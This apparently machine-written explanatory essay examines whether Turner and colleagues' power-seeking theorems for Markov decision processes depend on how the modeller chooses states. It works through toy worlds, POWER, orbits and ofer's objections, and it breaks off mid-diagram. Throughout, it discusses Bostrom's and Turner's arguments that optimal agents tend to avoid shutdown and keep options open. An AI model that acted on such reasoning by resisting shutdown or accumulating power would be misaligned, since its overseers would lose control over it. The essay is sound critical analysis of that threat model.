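# Do the power-seeking theorems for Markov decision processes depend on subjective modelling choices?

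## Markov decision processes and the claim that most goals favour keeping options open

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that always take the best action for their goal. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and several co-authors proved that in many simple model worlds, keeping options open, and in particular avoiding shutdown, is best for most goals. The results bear on a long-running argument about advanced artificial intelligence. Critics object that the results change when someone describes the same situation with a different list of states.

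Turner and his co-authors work with the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions over time. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after a given state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards), call the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent receives the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

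### A world with seven states

The following example adapts one of Turner's diagrams. Square brackets mark states where the agent still has a choice, and round brackets mark states it can never leave.

```
 [1] --right--> [2] --right--> [5] --right--> (6)
  |              |              |
 down           down           down
  |              |              |
  v              v              v
 (3)            (4)            (7)
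```

The agent starts in state 1. If it goes down, it lands in state 3 and stays there for good. If it goes right, it reaches state 2, where it can drop into state 4 or continue to state 5, and from state 5 it can reach state 6 or state 7. The four possible final states are therefore 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the agent can reach the last three only through state 2.

States 3, 4, 6 and 7 are terminal, which means that the agent stays there whatever action it takes. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room indefinitely but can also drive away is not in a terminal state. Shutdown is the usual example of a terminal state, since a switched-off machine has no further moves within the model. In the rest of this example, state 3 represents shutdown, and states 4, 6 and 7 represent three different ways of finishing a job.

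Every transition in the diagram is certain, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The general definition also allows random transitions. For example, going right from state 1 might lead to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Three states here offer a choice between two actions, so there are eight policies. Four of them go down immediately, and these differ only in what they would have done in states the agent never visits. The other four go right, so each action has the same number of policies. The theorems instead count the goals for which each action is best.

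### Why a far-sighted agent heads for the best terminal state

In this framework, a goal is a reward function. To compare policies under a reward function, one adds up the rewards the agent collects under each policy, usually giving later rewards less weight. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. In the handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto justifies discounting as the mathematically simplest way to handle an interaction of unbounded length. An optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted reward for a given reward function.

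Suppose the rewards in states 1 to 7 are, in order, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The agent can follow four routes, one to each terminal state. The table gives the discounted total reward for each route, multiplied by (1 − γ) to turn it into a weighted average of the rewards along the way. This factor is the same for every route, so it doesn't change the ranking.

| Route ends in | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
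|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 3 | 0.300 | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.6 |
| State 4 | 0.125 | 0.261 | 0.296 | 0.3 |
| State 6 | 0.175 | 0.682 | 0.876 | 0.9 |
| State 7 | 0.125 | 0.391 | 0.488 | 0.5 |

At γ = 0.5 the best policy goes down into shutdown, because state 3 gives a decent reward immediately and state 6 is three steps away. At γ = 0.9 the best policy goes right and continues to state 6. The best policy changes at a discount rate of about 0.77.

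The last column repeats the rewards of the terminal states because only those rewards count in the limit as γ approaches 1. If a route takes *k* steps to reach its terminal state, that state receives a share γ^*k* of the total weight, and the states along the way split the remaining 1 − γ^*k*. For any fixed *k*, the terminal share approaches 1 as γ does. For state 6, three steps away, it is 0.125 at γ = 0.5 and 0.970 at γ = 0.99, since the agent collects the reward of state 6 at every step after passing once through state 5.

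For discount rates close enough to 1, the optimal policy goes to whichever reachable terminal state has the highest reward (leaving ties aside). The threshold depends on the rewards, and is higher when the two best terminal states have similar rewards or when one of the routes has a large reward along it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also uses a criterion that removes the threshold. A policy is average-optimal if it maximises the average reward per step over an endless run, and under that criterion the states on the way to a terminal state have no influence.

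### Many reward functions at once

So far the example has had one reward function, but a different one could make any of the four outcomes best. Turner and colleagues therefore fix the states, actions and transition probabilities, which together they call a rewardless MDP, and let the reward function vary. They say one might do this because an engineer may know the environment a system will run in but not the exact reward it will optimise, or because someone may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody knows yet.

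A reward distribution expresses that uncertainty as a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent might have. In the seven-state world, a reward function is a list of seven numbers, so a reward distribution gives the probability of each possible list.

The simplest kind of distribution over reward functions has independent and identically distributed (IID) rewards. Each state's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For rewards in that range, the uniform version is also the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that it assumes the least about the rewards beyond their range.

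In the long run, only the four terminal rewards matter in this example. If rewards are IID from any continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each terminal reward is equally likely to be the largest. Going right is therefore optimal with probability 3/4, because three of the four terminal states lie that way and only state 3 lies to the left. Three terminal states can still be reached from state 2, and going on to state 5 is optimal with probability 2/3 by the same reasoning. From state 5, the two remaining outcomes are equally likely to be best, so neither action is favoured.

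It also disappears for a completely short-sighted agent. At a discount rate of zero, only the next state's reward counts, so an agent in state 1 compares one randomly drawn reward for state 2 with one for state 3, and each is higher half the time.

Each optimal policy goes to one destination and stays there. Three of the four possible destinations are reached through state 2, so agents with quite different goals make the same first move, even though none of them values options for their own sake.

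The 3/4 probability depends on both parts of the IID assumption. "Identically distributed" means that no state has an advantage before the draws. If the reward for state 3 were drawn from between 2 and 3 and all the others from between 0 and 1, going down would always be optimal for a far-sighted agent. "Independent" means that one state's reward gives no information about another's. If states 4, 6 and 7 always shared a single reward, there would be only two draws to compare, and the probability of going right would fall to 1/2, although the diagram would look the same.

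The assumption is plainly false as a description of real goals. A designer who wants a finished report will give similar rewards to similar versions of it, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The assumption serves as a neutral starting point, and the early theorems needed it. In a forum post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner (2020) writes that the results then covered infinitely far-sighted optimal policies in finite deterministic MDPs, with IID rewards from a continuous and bounded distribution. Later versions of the theorems drop the IID condition and instead count rearrangements of rewards among the states.

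### Instrumental convergence

The idea that agents with different goals would take the same first step is older than the theorems. It is usually called instrumental convergence, and the standard statement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that achieving certain intermediate aims makes an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals" and in many kinds of situation. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those aims.

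Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. If an agent's goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent could do something for that goal later if it still existed, so it has a reason to preserve itself. This reason doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Bostrom imagines machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi, and even these would have a reason to keep running. He adds that for software that can copy itself or move between bodies, the survival of one particular machine may matter little.

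Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement conflates two claims. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve any of a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Thorstad, who criticises how others use the theorems, illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

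MDPs rule out this gap by assumption. The reward function has to contain everything the agent weighs, including its scruples, and an optimal policy does whatever scores highest overall. An agent with Thorstad's scruples would have a reward function that ranks the robbery low. This leaves open which reward functions real agents have and whether they behave anywhere near optimally.

The theorems make Bostrom's argument more precise in two ways. Turner and colleagues give "most reward functions" an exact meaning, whereas Bostrom attaches no measure to "a wide range of final goals". They also identify features of the transition structure that suffice for the result, where Bostrom appeals to scenarios. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all those available after another, the first action tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues also define a measure,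 POWER, of how well an agent can do on average from a given state, and prove that under suitable conditions the actions that lead to higher POWER tend to be optimal.

This was partly an answer to sceptics. Turner and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and others for the suggestion that fears of power-seeking machines may come from projecting human traits onto software. In the seven-state world, the preference for going right comes from the arrows and the reward distribution, with no human traits involved. Turner and colleagues caution that their proofs concern optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent can observe the whole state, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that the results do not prove that a future superintelligent system will seek power.

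Even within those limits, the 3/4 in the example comes from counting terminal states. Under IID rewards, each listed state gets its own reward draw, and the diagram lists one terminal state below state 1 and three beyond state 2. The definition of an MDP has no rule for deciding which states to list. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto discuss what helps a learning system perform well and call the choice of representation "at present more art than science". This leaves open who decides what counts as one state and whether that decision changes the result.

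## What the theorems prove and under which conditions

Whether the choice of states matters to the power-seeking theorems depends on what Turner and colleagues count in them. They count the ways an agent can distribute its time over the listed states and the ways to assign rewards to those states. The definitions used here come from the latest version of their paper and differ considerably from those in the first.

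### How an agent can spend its time

A policy and a starting state determine how often the agent visits each state. The discounted visit distribution has one entry per state, which adds up the agent's visits to that state, counting a visit after *t* steps as γ^*t*. If transitions are random, each entry is the expected total.

In the seven-state world with γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the route to state 6 and stays there forever has a discounted visit count of 1 for state 1, 0.9 for state 2, 0.81 for state 5 and 7.29 for state 6. These counts add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), as they do for every policy. To find a policy's value for a reward function, one multiplies each count by the reward of its state and adds the products.

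An agent in state 1 has eight policies but only four visit distributions, one for each terminal state. From state 2 it has three visit distributions, and from state 3 it has one, because every policy leaves it there. In the theorems, these sets of visit distributions represent the agent's options.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and their measure of it is:

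```
POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]
```

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state *s*, the highest discounted total reward any policy can earn from there under a given reward function. R(s) is the reward of *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent collects it whatever it does next. E is the average over the reward distribution. The remaining visits have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the remaining total into a weighted average reward per step. Without that fraction, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

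The best policy can differ from one reward function to the next, so POWER is the average success of many agents with different goals, each following the best policy for its own goal, rather than the average success of one policy across all those goals.

Suppose the rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1. In state 3 the agent has a single option, so POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2, at every discount rate. From state 2, a far-sighted agent can settle in the best of three terminal states. The largest of *k* uniform draws averages k/(k + 1), so the long-run POWER of state 2 is 3/4. At lower discount rates the reward in state 5 also counts, and the POWER of state 2 is exactly 2/3 + γ²/12.

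The same calculation gives state 1 a long-run POWER of 4/5 and state 5 a long-run POWER of 2/3. An agent on its way to state 6 loses POWER at every step, from 4/5 to 3/4 to 2/3 to 1/2. This is why Turner and colleagues define POWER-seeking as a comparison between actions at the same state. An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has higher POWER on average. In state 1, going right seeks more POWER than going down, because going right leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going down leads to one with POWER 1/2.

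The definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that this is awkward, because some policy has the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They illustrate this with a world that has five terminal states, two of which can each be reached only by one exact action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the long-run POWER of the starting state is 5/6. Replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows lowers this to 3/4 for an agent that hasn't found those two actions, and to 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random.

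### Optimality probability

The optimality probability of an action is the probability, over the reward distribution, that at least one optimal policy takes that action. If two actions are both optimal for some reward function, that function counts towards both.

In the seven-state world with uniform IID rewards, going right from state 1 has an optimality probability of 1/2 + γ/6 + γ³/12.

| γ | Probability that going right is optimal | POWER of state 2 | POWER of state 3 |
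|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.594 | 0.688 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.734 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.5 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.5 |

The two figures of 0.750 in the last row agree only by coincidence. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below *x* is *x*², the long-run POWER of state 2 rises to 6/7 and that of state 3 to 2/3, because POWER depends on how large the rewards are. The probability that going right is optimal stays at 3/4, because in the long run it depends here only on which terminal state has the largest reward.

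Proving that an action leads to more POWER does not prove that most optimal agents take it, because an action can lead to more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a state with a long-run POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with 2/3, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3. Every long-run outcome available after going northeast is also available after going north, but for most goals the northern route is a detour. In a story Turner has told with the same structure, college opens two careers, while trade school opens a third and leaves college possible afterwards. Trade school keeps more careers open, but someone who wants either of the college careers should go straight to college.

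### Orbits and the exact sense of "most"

There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven rewards of the earlier example to the seven states, and the resulting reward functions form the orbit of the original one. Under the average-reward criterion, only the rewards of the four terminal states matter. Each terminal state has the largest of these four rewards equally often, so going right is best for 3,780 of the reward functions and going down for 1,260. Any other seven different rewards give the same split.

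Lists with repeated numbers have smaller orbits. If one state has reward 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has seven members. Going right is strictly better for three of them, going down is strictly better for one, and the other three are ties because the agent only passes through the state with reward 1.

The orbit of a reward distribution is the set of all distributions obtained by permuting which state gets which reward. Turner and colleagues use orbits to define "most" without picking a distribution. Action *a* tends to be optimal over action *b* if, for every starting distribution, at least as many orbit members give *a* the higher optimality probability as give *b* the higher one. Ties count for neither side. Turner and colleagues compare the POWER of two states in the same way.

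This is a weak sense of "most", since an even split satisfies it. Turner and colleagues therefore also prove that when one option set is strictly larger than the other in the relevant sense, the reverse claim is false, so for at least one starting distribution a strict majority favours the larger set.

Permuting the states leaves an IID reward distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. Whatever holds for most of the orbit therefore holds for that distribution. For any other distribution, the theorems do not establish whether it belongs to the majority.

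In the previous section's example, the reward of state 3 lies between 2 and 3 and all other rewards lie between 0 and 1. The orbit has seven members, one for each state that could have the high reward. In the long run, going right has the higher optimality probability in six of them. The exception is the original distribution, under which going down is certain to be best. Someone whose beliefs about an agent's reward match that distribution should expect the agent to go down, and the theorem does not contradict this.

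This is central to one of Thorstad's objections. He argues that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them, so we cannot directly infer its behaviour from facts about the orbit. He suggests that the most natural way to make such facts relevant is to suppose that the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values, for instance after slightly different training. Turner and colleagues answer that even well-meaning designers may find it hard to specify the members of an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. They do not derive this claim about the difficulty of design from the theorems.

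### When one option set contains a copy of another

To compare two sets of options, Turner and colleagues check whether the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. It does if swapping the labels of some states in pairs turns every visit distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set. They may ignore any visit distribution in the smaller set that is not the unique best choice for any reward function.

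If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. The result comparing two actions also requires that the states the agent can reach after either one be out of reach if it takes any third action instead. The action with the larger option set then tends to be optimal.

The proof works by swapping the rewards of the matched states. If a reward distribution favours the action with fewer options, the swapped distribution favours the action with more options, because the rewards that made the smaller set attractive are now in the larger set. Repeating the swap restores the original distribution, so two different distributions never turn into the same one. Each orbit member that favours the smaller set therefore has its own partner that favours the larger set.

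Turner and colleagues apply this to a world with two rooms. After entering the right room, the agent can go to either of two inner states, stay in either one, or move between them. The left room is the same except that the agent can't stay in the upper inner state. The agent can't go back from either room. Swapping each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right room turns every way of spending time on the left into a way of spending time on the right. Going right therefore tends to be optimal over going left, whether the agent is short-sighted or far-sighted.

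Visit distributions are hard to match because the timing of the visits must match too. In the seven-state world, going down takes the agent to its final state in one step, while going right takes at least two. Swapping labels cannot change that, so the result for all discount rates does not apply.

Because of this failure, a tendency can hold for one reward distribution and fail for the orbit of another. One example uses seven rewards that fall short of 1 by 1, 1/100, 1/10,000 and so on. At γ = 0.5, a route is about as bad as its worst state, and an agent that goes right has to pass through state 2 first, so going down is best for 3,024 of the 5,040 rearrangements of these rewards. But with uniform rewards at the same discount rate, the table above gives going right a probability of 0.594.

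### When one action leads to more long-run outcomes

The timing problem disappears in the limit as γ approaches 1. In this limit, a visit distribution reduces to the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. An agent that ends in a terminal state spends all its time there, and an agent that alternates between two states for ever spends half its time in each. In a deterministic world, each such distribution belongs to a cycle, and a state where the agent can stay is a cycle of length one.

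Their main theorem concerns two sets of these long-run outcomes, all reachable from the same starting state. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and neither set shares any states with the other outcomes that could be uniquely best, then average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. A companion result is that if the long-run outcomes available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER in the limit for most reward distributions.

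In the seven-state world, the larger set consists of states 4, 6 and 7, and the smaller set contains only state 3. Swapping state 3 with state 4 gives the required copy, and there are no other outcomes that could interfere. This one swap guarantees that at least half of the orbit favours going right, leaving ties aside. The actual share is three quarters, because swapping state 3 with state 6 or state 7 also works. Turner and colleagues leave for future work the question of how strong the tendency is in worlds with several such swaps.

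A corollary covers shutdown. If an agent can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given one of them. This applies equally to states 3 and 6, each of which is the best final state for only a quarter of the orbit. It also applies to a spot in the middle of a room where a robot could idle, but the robot can pass through that spot and leave. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in the many models that represent it as a terminal state. The corollary concerns one listed state at a time, which matters if a model lists shutdown as several states.

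The theorem also requires cycle lengths to match. Suppose that going down led to an endless alternation between two states, while the options on the right stayed the same. Splitting time evenly between two states is not a relabelled version of staying in one, so the right would contain no copy of the option below and the theorem would not apply. Going right would still tend to be optimal. The average of two rewards cannot exceed the larger one, so with five different rewards, going down can be best only if the largest falls on one of the two alternating states, which happens in two fifths of the rearrangements. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for the tendency but not necessary.

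### Pac-Man with a random ghost

The most persistent critic of these conditions has been ofer, a commenter on the forums where Turner presented the work. One of ofer's objections concerns Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner models the game with its usual dynamics but without the score, and assumes that losing the last life leads to a terminal state showing the final configuration. He writes that when the discount rate is near 1, it is optimal under most reward functions to avoid dying to the ghost immediately.

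Now suppose that one ghost moves at random. If the player runs into a ghost straight away, the game is certain to end on one particular game-over screen. If the player survives, no policy can guarantee any particular final screen, since the ghosts' positions are part of the state. Every long-run distribution after surviving is therefore spread over several states, so none of them can be a copy of the single-state distribution after dying, and the theorem doesn't apply. ofer asked for an example of a world where every transition involves randomness and the main claim does apply.

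A small change to the seven-state world shows how much depends on this. Suppose that after going right, the agent reaches its intended terminal state with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. With uniform IID rewards, going right is still optimal in the long run with probability 0.71, down from 0.75. But with the earlier list of rewards, one outcome is far worse than all the others, the next worst is far worse than the rest, and so on. Going right now always risks the worst outcome on that side, so going down to shutdown is optimal for three quarters of the rearrangements in the orbit, even though three of the four outcomes still lie on the right.

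ofer's objection applies to the conclusion itself, which fails in some worlds with random dynamics, at least in the strong form that covers every starting distribution. Turner and colleagues concede in the latest version of the paper that irregular randomness in the dynamics can make their matching condition hard to satisfy. Randomness with the same pattern on both sides is not a problem, because a swap can still match the two sets of outcomes.

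### The one-way street

Another of ofer's examples has no randomness and consists of five states in a row. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move on to the next, but it can never go back, so ofer compares it to a car in a one-way street. The fifth state is terminal and represents shutdown.

With uniform IID rewards and γ near 1, the figures are as follows.

| Current state | POWER after staying | POWER after moving on | Probability that moving on is optimal |
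|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Staying always preserves more POWER, but in the first three states most reward functions make it optimal to move on, because the best place to stop is more likely to be somewhere ahead than the current state. ofer accepted that such environments exist, but objected to the claim in the paper's abstract of power-seeking for most beliefs about the reward function "in these environments", because it came without a simple description of those environments. By ofer's count, a reader had to get through about 19 non-trivial definitions to find out which they were.

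Turner replied with a simpler rule for agents that maximise average reward, which compares the cycles the agent can still reach after each of two actions. If the cycles after one action match a subset of the cycles after the other, and the two collections have no cycle in common, the action with more cycles tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. The one-way street violates the second requirement, because an agent that stays in state 1 can still reach states 2 to 5 later, the same states it can reach by moving on. Turner accepted that the paper needed to explain this better. He added that shutdown meets the requirement automatically, since an agent that has shut down can do nothing else and its final state is cut off from everything it could do while running.

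Turner also pointed out that the theorem about where agents end up still holds in this example. The fifth state is the best place to stop for only one reward function in five, so the other four keep the agent out of shutdown permanently. He is right, but the theorem describes where the agent ends up, while ofer's table describes which step it takes next. A claim about final states determines the next step at a fork where the agent can't go back and the branches don't overlap, but not in the one-way street. Nor does it determine whether the agent makes a reversible move, since an agent that can undo an action gives up no long-run outcome by taking it.

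The two also disagreed about a robot crossing a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, since an agent with an intact vase can still break it later. ofer objected that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a mirror image that favours a broken one. Turner then narrowed the claim to say that most agents will not break the vase immediately, though they may well break it eventually.

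Turner and ofer can both be right under the average-reward criterion. Half of the goals that depend on the vase's state require breaking it eventually, but waiting one more step is still optimal for them because a finite delay doesn't change a long-run average. Waiting is therefore optimal for every goal, while breaking the vase now is optimal only for some. With a discount rate below 1, a delay can reduce the discounted reward, and the answer depends on whether the option sets also match in timing. Turner and ofer did not settle that part of the dispute.

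### How the claims changed between versions

In the first version of the paper, Turner and colleagues proved an exact ratio for deterministic worlds with IID rewards. If all the agent's possible long-run outcomes are cycles of length one, then in the limit the probability that the best one lies in a given group is that group's share of the total. This gives the 3/4 in the seven-state world. They assumed identical distributions because without that assumption they "could not prove much of interest", since someone could tailor a distribution to make any part of the world look like a common goal.

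The first version also had a theorem that linked POWER to optimal behaviour. With uniform rewards, if one next state contributed 100 times as much POWER as another, optimal policies were at least 50 times as likely to pass through it. Rohin Shah, who later became a co-author, and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this was a problematic proof of power-seeking because a state's contribution already included the probability that an optimal policy would go there, so both sides of the comparison depended on the same quantity. Turner accepted the point and softened his claims. The first version concluded that the far-sighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents acting in the real world are "malign", but the conclusion of the latest version contains no similar statement.

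An intermediate version allowed random transitions but kept IID rewards. In it, Turner and colleagues proved that the diagram alone does not always determine which of two actions is more likely to be optimal. In one example, going up and going right are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are uniformly distributed. When high rewards are more common, with the chance of a reward below *x* equal to *x*², going up becomes more likely to be optimal, with probability about 0.54 for γ = 0.5.

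The latest version uses orbits, which extends the result to every reward distribution, provided the matching conditions hold, but weakens the conclusion from an exact share to "at least as many". Even so, ofer advised readers not to cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about the dangers of AI. Turner agreed with the advice, but thought the warning had been useful a year earlier, when it was "a very different paper", and was no longer needed for the new version.

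## How redescribing the states changes the result

The objection about the choice of states also came from ofer, in response to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which argues that there is reason to worry that future AI systems will seek power over people. ofer commented that the draft used "power" in its everyday sense, while the definition in Turner's paper, which the draft cited, captured something else. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, disagreed, and ofer developed the objection in their exchange, *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

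ofer began with a student who takes a gap year. At a discount rate near 1, an agent keeps the most POWER by staying in a first state from which it can still reach everything else, just as the student keeps every option by not starting college. But someone who has just paid college tuition, or has just had a vaccination, doesn't become less powerful in the ordinary sense by losing the choice of whether to do so. Turner replied that the answer depends on time preferences. For a very patient student, closing off some careers for good does lower POWER. For an impatient one, college brings more careers within reach quickly, which raises it.

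ofer then turned to the list of states. Suppose every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so that the diagram is a tree whose branches never rejoin, with the same number of branches at every fork. Under IID rewards, ofer pointed out, all the states the agent can reach in a given number of steps then have equal POWER. Turner objected that this implies infinitely many states, which the theorems don't cover. He added that a fuller analysis might describe the world through the concepts a planning agent has learned. ofer answered that a finite tree is enough, as long as the agent stays put once it reaches the end of a branch.

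ofer used the example of a student's blog to show how easily a model turns into such a tree. The student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog's text in the state. Without the blog, a student who goes to the library and then the gym may end the day in the same state as one who goes to the gym first. With the blog, these are two different states, and no later actions can lead from them to the same state. Adding the blog changes nothing else in the student's life, but by ofer's argument it removes the differences in POWER between the student's choices.

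Turner called such modelling choices "really weird" and denied that the resulting diagram still models the original situation well. But he granted that there is "some dependence on modelling choices", and said that one should check whether the conclusions hold under plausible ones. ofer thought the problem also arose in less weird cases, because a state that lists the position of every atom would have the same effect without any blog. But ofer came to think that in many simpler models, including many grid worlds, POWER with IID rewards may match the ordinary idea of power well.

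### The premises of the objection

In its general form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Several different lists of states describe the same situation.
2. The theorems give different answers for different lists.
3. Nothing objective selects one list over the others.

Therefore, the results depend on the modeller's subjective choices.

ofer's own claim was narrower. It was that POWER depends on arbitrary choices in the design of the diagram unless one uses a well-chosen reward distribution. The general form is closer to the version that Turner sets out in order to reject it in *MDPs are not subjective*. There he imagines someone saying that the shutdown state in the seven-state world is really "a million different states which just happen to seem similar to us". Turner writes that he used to accept this argument. He now rejects the premise that nothing objective selects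 a list, because he thinks the agent's inputs and actions do.

The premise about different answers doesn't imply that any theorem is false. Each theorem states what most reward functions favour in an MDP that meets certain conditions, so the answer can change with the MDP without contradiction. Calling the results subjective therefore also requires the premise about selection. The worked examples below apply the definitions to illustrate how much the answers can differ. They are not findings by ofer or Turner.

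### Splitting the shutdown state

State splitting replaces one state with several that the original description did not distinguish. In the seven-state world, suppose a modeller replaces state 3 with *k* shutdown states, which might differ in the position of the machine's arm when the power goes off. The agent can choose which of them to enter, and each gets its own independent reward.

A far-sighted agent now has 3 + *k* final states to choose from, and three of them are still to the right. Under IID rewards, going right is therefore optimal with probability 3/(3 + *k*). This is 3/4 in the original model, where *k* = 1, 1/2 when *k* = 3, and about three in a million with Turner's million shutdown states.

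Once *k* exceeds 3, the shutdown states contain a relabelled copy of the three states on the right, so the main theorem implies that average-optimal policies tend to end in shutdown. The corollary about shutdown still holds, since with a million shutdown states the agent almost always avoids any particular one. But the agent still almost always ends up in some shutdown state.

The split also affects short-sighted agents. At a discount rate of zero, the agent compares the reward of state 2 with the highest of the *k* shutdown rewards, so going right is optimal with probability 1/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 3, the probability is 1/4, down from 1/2 before the split.

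POWER can respond differently from optimality probability. If the agent picks its shutdown state with its first action, each way of going down leads to a terminal state with a POWER of 1/2 under uniform rewards. Going right still leads to state 2, with a long-run POWER of 3/4. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than any way of going down, however large *k* is, even when going right is optimal for almost no reward function.

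Suppose instead that a single "down" action leads to an entry state, where the agent picks one of the *k* shutdown states. The long-run POWER of the entry state is *k*/(*k* + 1), which exceeds 3/4 when *k* > 3. The far-sighted agent can choose from the same final states in both versions, but whether going right or going down leads to more POWER depends on whether the agent picks the shutdown state one step earlier or later.

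Splitting states can also make going right more likely to be optimal. If a modeller divides state 6 into a million states that the agent can choose among, going right becomes almost certain to be optimal. Merging states 4, 6 and 7 into a single "job finished" state instead lowers the probability to 1/2. In general, with *m* final states on the right and *k* below, the probability is *m*/(*m* + *k*), so a modeller who can choose both numbers can get any fraction between 0 and 1.

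Some redescriptions make no difference, however. Suppose the machine has a lamp that the agent can leave on or off in every final state, including shutdown. Listing the lamp's setting turns four final states into eight, six of them to the right, so the probability stays at 3/4. If the agent can only use the lamp while the machine is running, there are seven final states, six of them to the right, and the probability is 6/7. In the long run, added detail that the agent controls changes the probability only if it multiplies the number of final states by more on one side than on the other.

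Turner said in the TurnTrout thread that he could prove that, over a large range of changes to a model, most distributions still agree that some obvious states have more POWER than others. In these examples, the long-run tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only if there are at least as many shutdown states as other final states. Three shutdown states are enough in the seven-state world. In Pac-Man, where Turner and colleagues count thousands of long-run outcomes for a player who avoids the ghost, splitting the game-over screen into a handful of screens would barely matter. Turner's claim is reasonable for small changes, but the objection allows a split of any size.

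### When chance picks the copy

The result also depends on whether the agent can choose among the copies. Suppose there is only one way of going down, which leads to each of the *k* shutdown states with equal probability. The agent knows its reward function but can't influence which shutdown state it reaches. In the long run, going down is therefore worth the average of *k* rewards, while going right is still worth the highest of three.

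With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, going right is optimal with probability 7/8 − 1/(8*k*).

| Number of shutdown states, *k* | Probability that going right is optimal if the agent picks | Probability that going right is optimal if chance picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.813 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.863 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.874 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.875 |

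The average of a very large number of uniform draws is almost exactly 1/2, so going down is best only if the rewards of states 4, 6 and 7 all fall below 1/2. This happens with probability 1/8, which gives the limit of 7/8.

If the agent can choose between the million shutdown states, going right is almost never the best choice, because each extra state is another chance of a very high reward. If chance chooses, going right becomes slightly more attractive than before, because a high reward in one shutdown state mostly gets averaged away. Describing shutdown as "really" a million states therefore reverses the result only if the agent can choose between them.

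The rise towards 7/8 depends on the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that most rewards are low and a few are high, with the chance of a reward below *x* equal to the fourth root of *x*. The average reward is then 0.2, and about two thirds of draws fall below it. The best of three draws falls below the average more often than it does under the uniform distribution, and as *k* grows, the probability that going right is optimal declines from 0.75 towards 0.70. When the agent chooses, the shape of the distribution makes no difference, because only the ranking of the rewards matters.

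### Adding a log of past actions

ofer's blog changes the diagram in a more systematic way. Unrolling means adding a record of past actions to the state, so that different action sequences never lead to the same state. The following small world shows the effect. The agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. If its first action is *a*, it dies. If its first action is *b*, it survives and makes two further choices between *a* and *b*, which lead to one of four final outcomes, W, X, Y or Z.

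```
Without a log

 start --a--> dead
 start --b--> alive --two choices--> W, X, Y or Z

With a log that continues after death

 start --a--> dead  --two choices--> dead+aaa, dead+aab,
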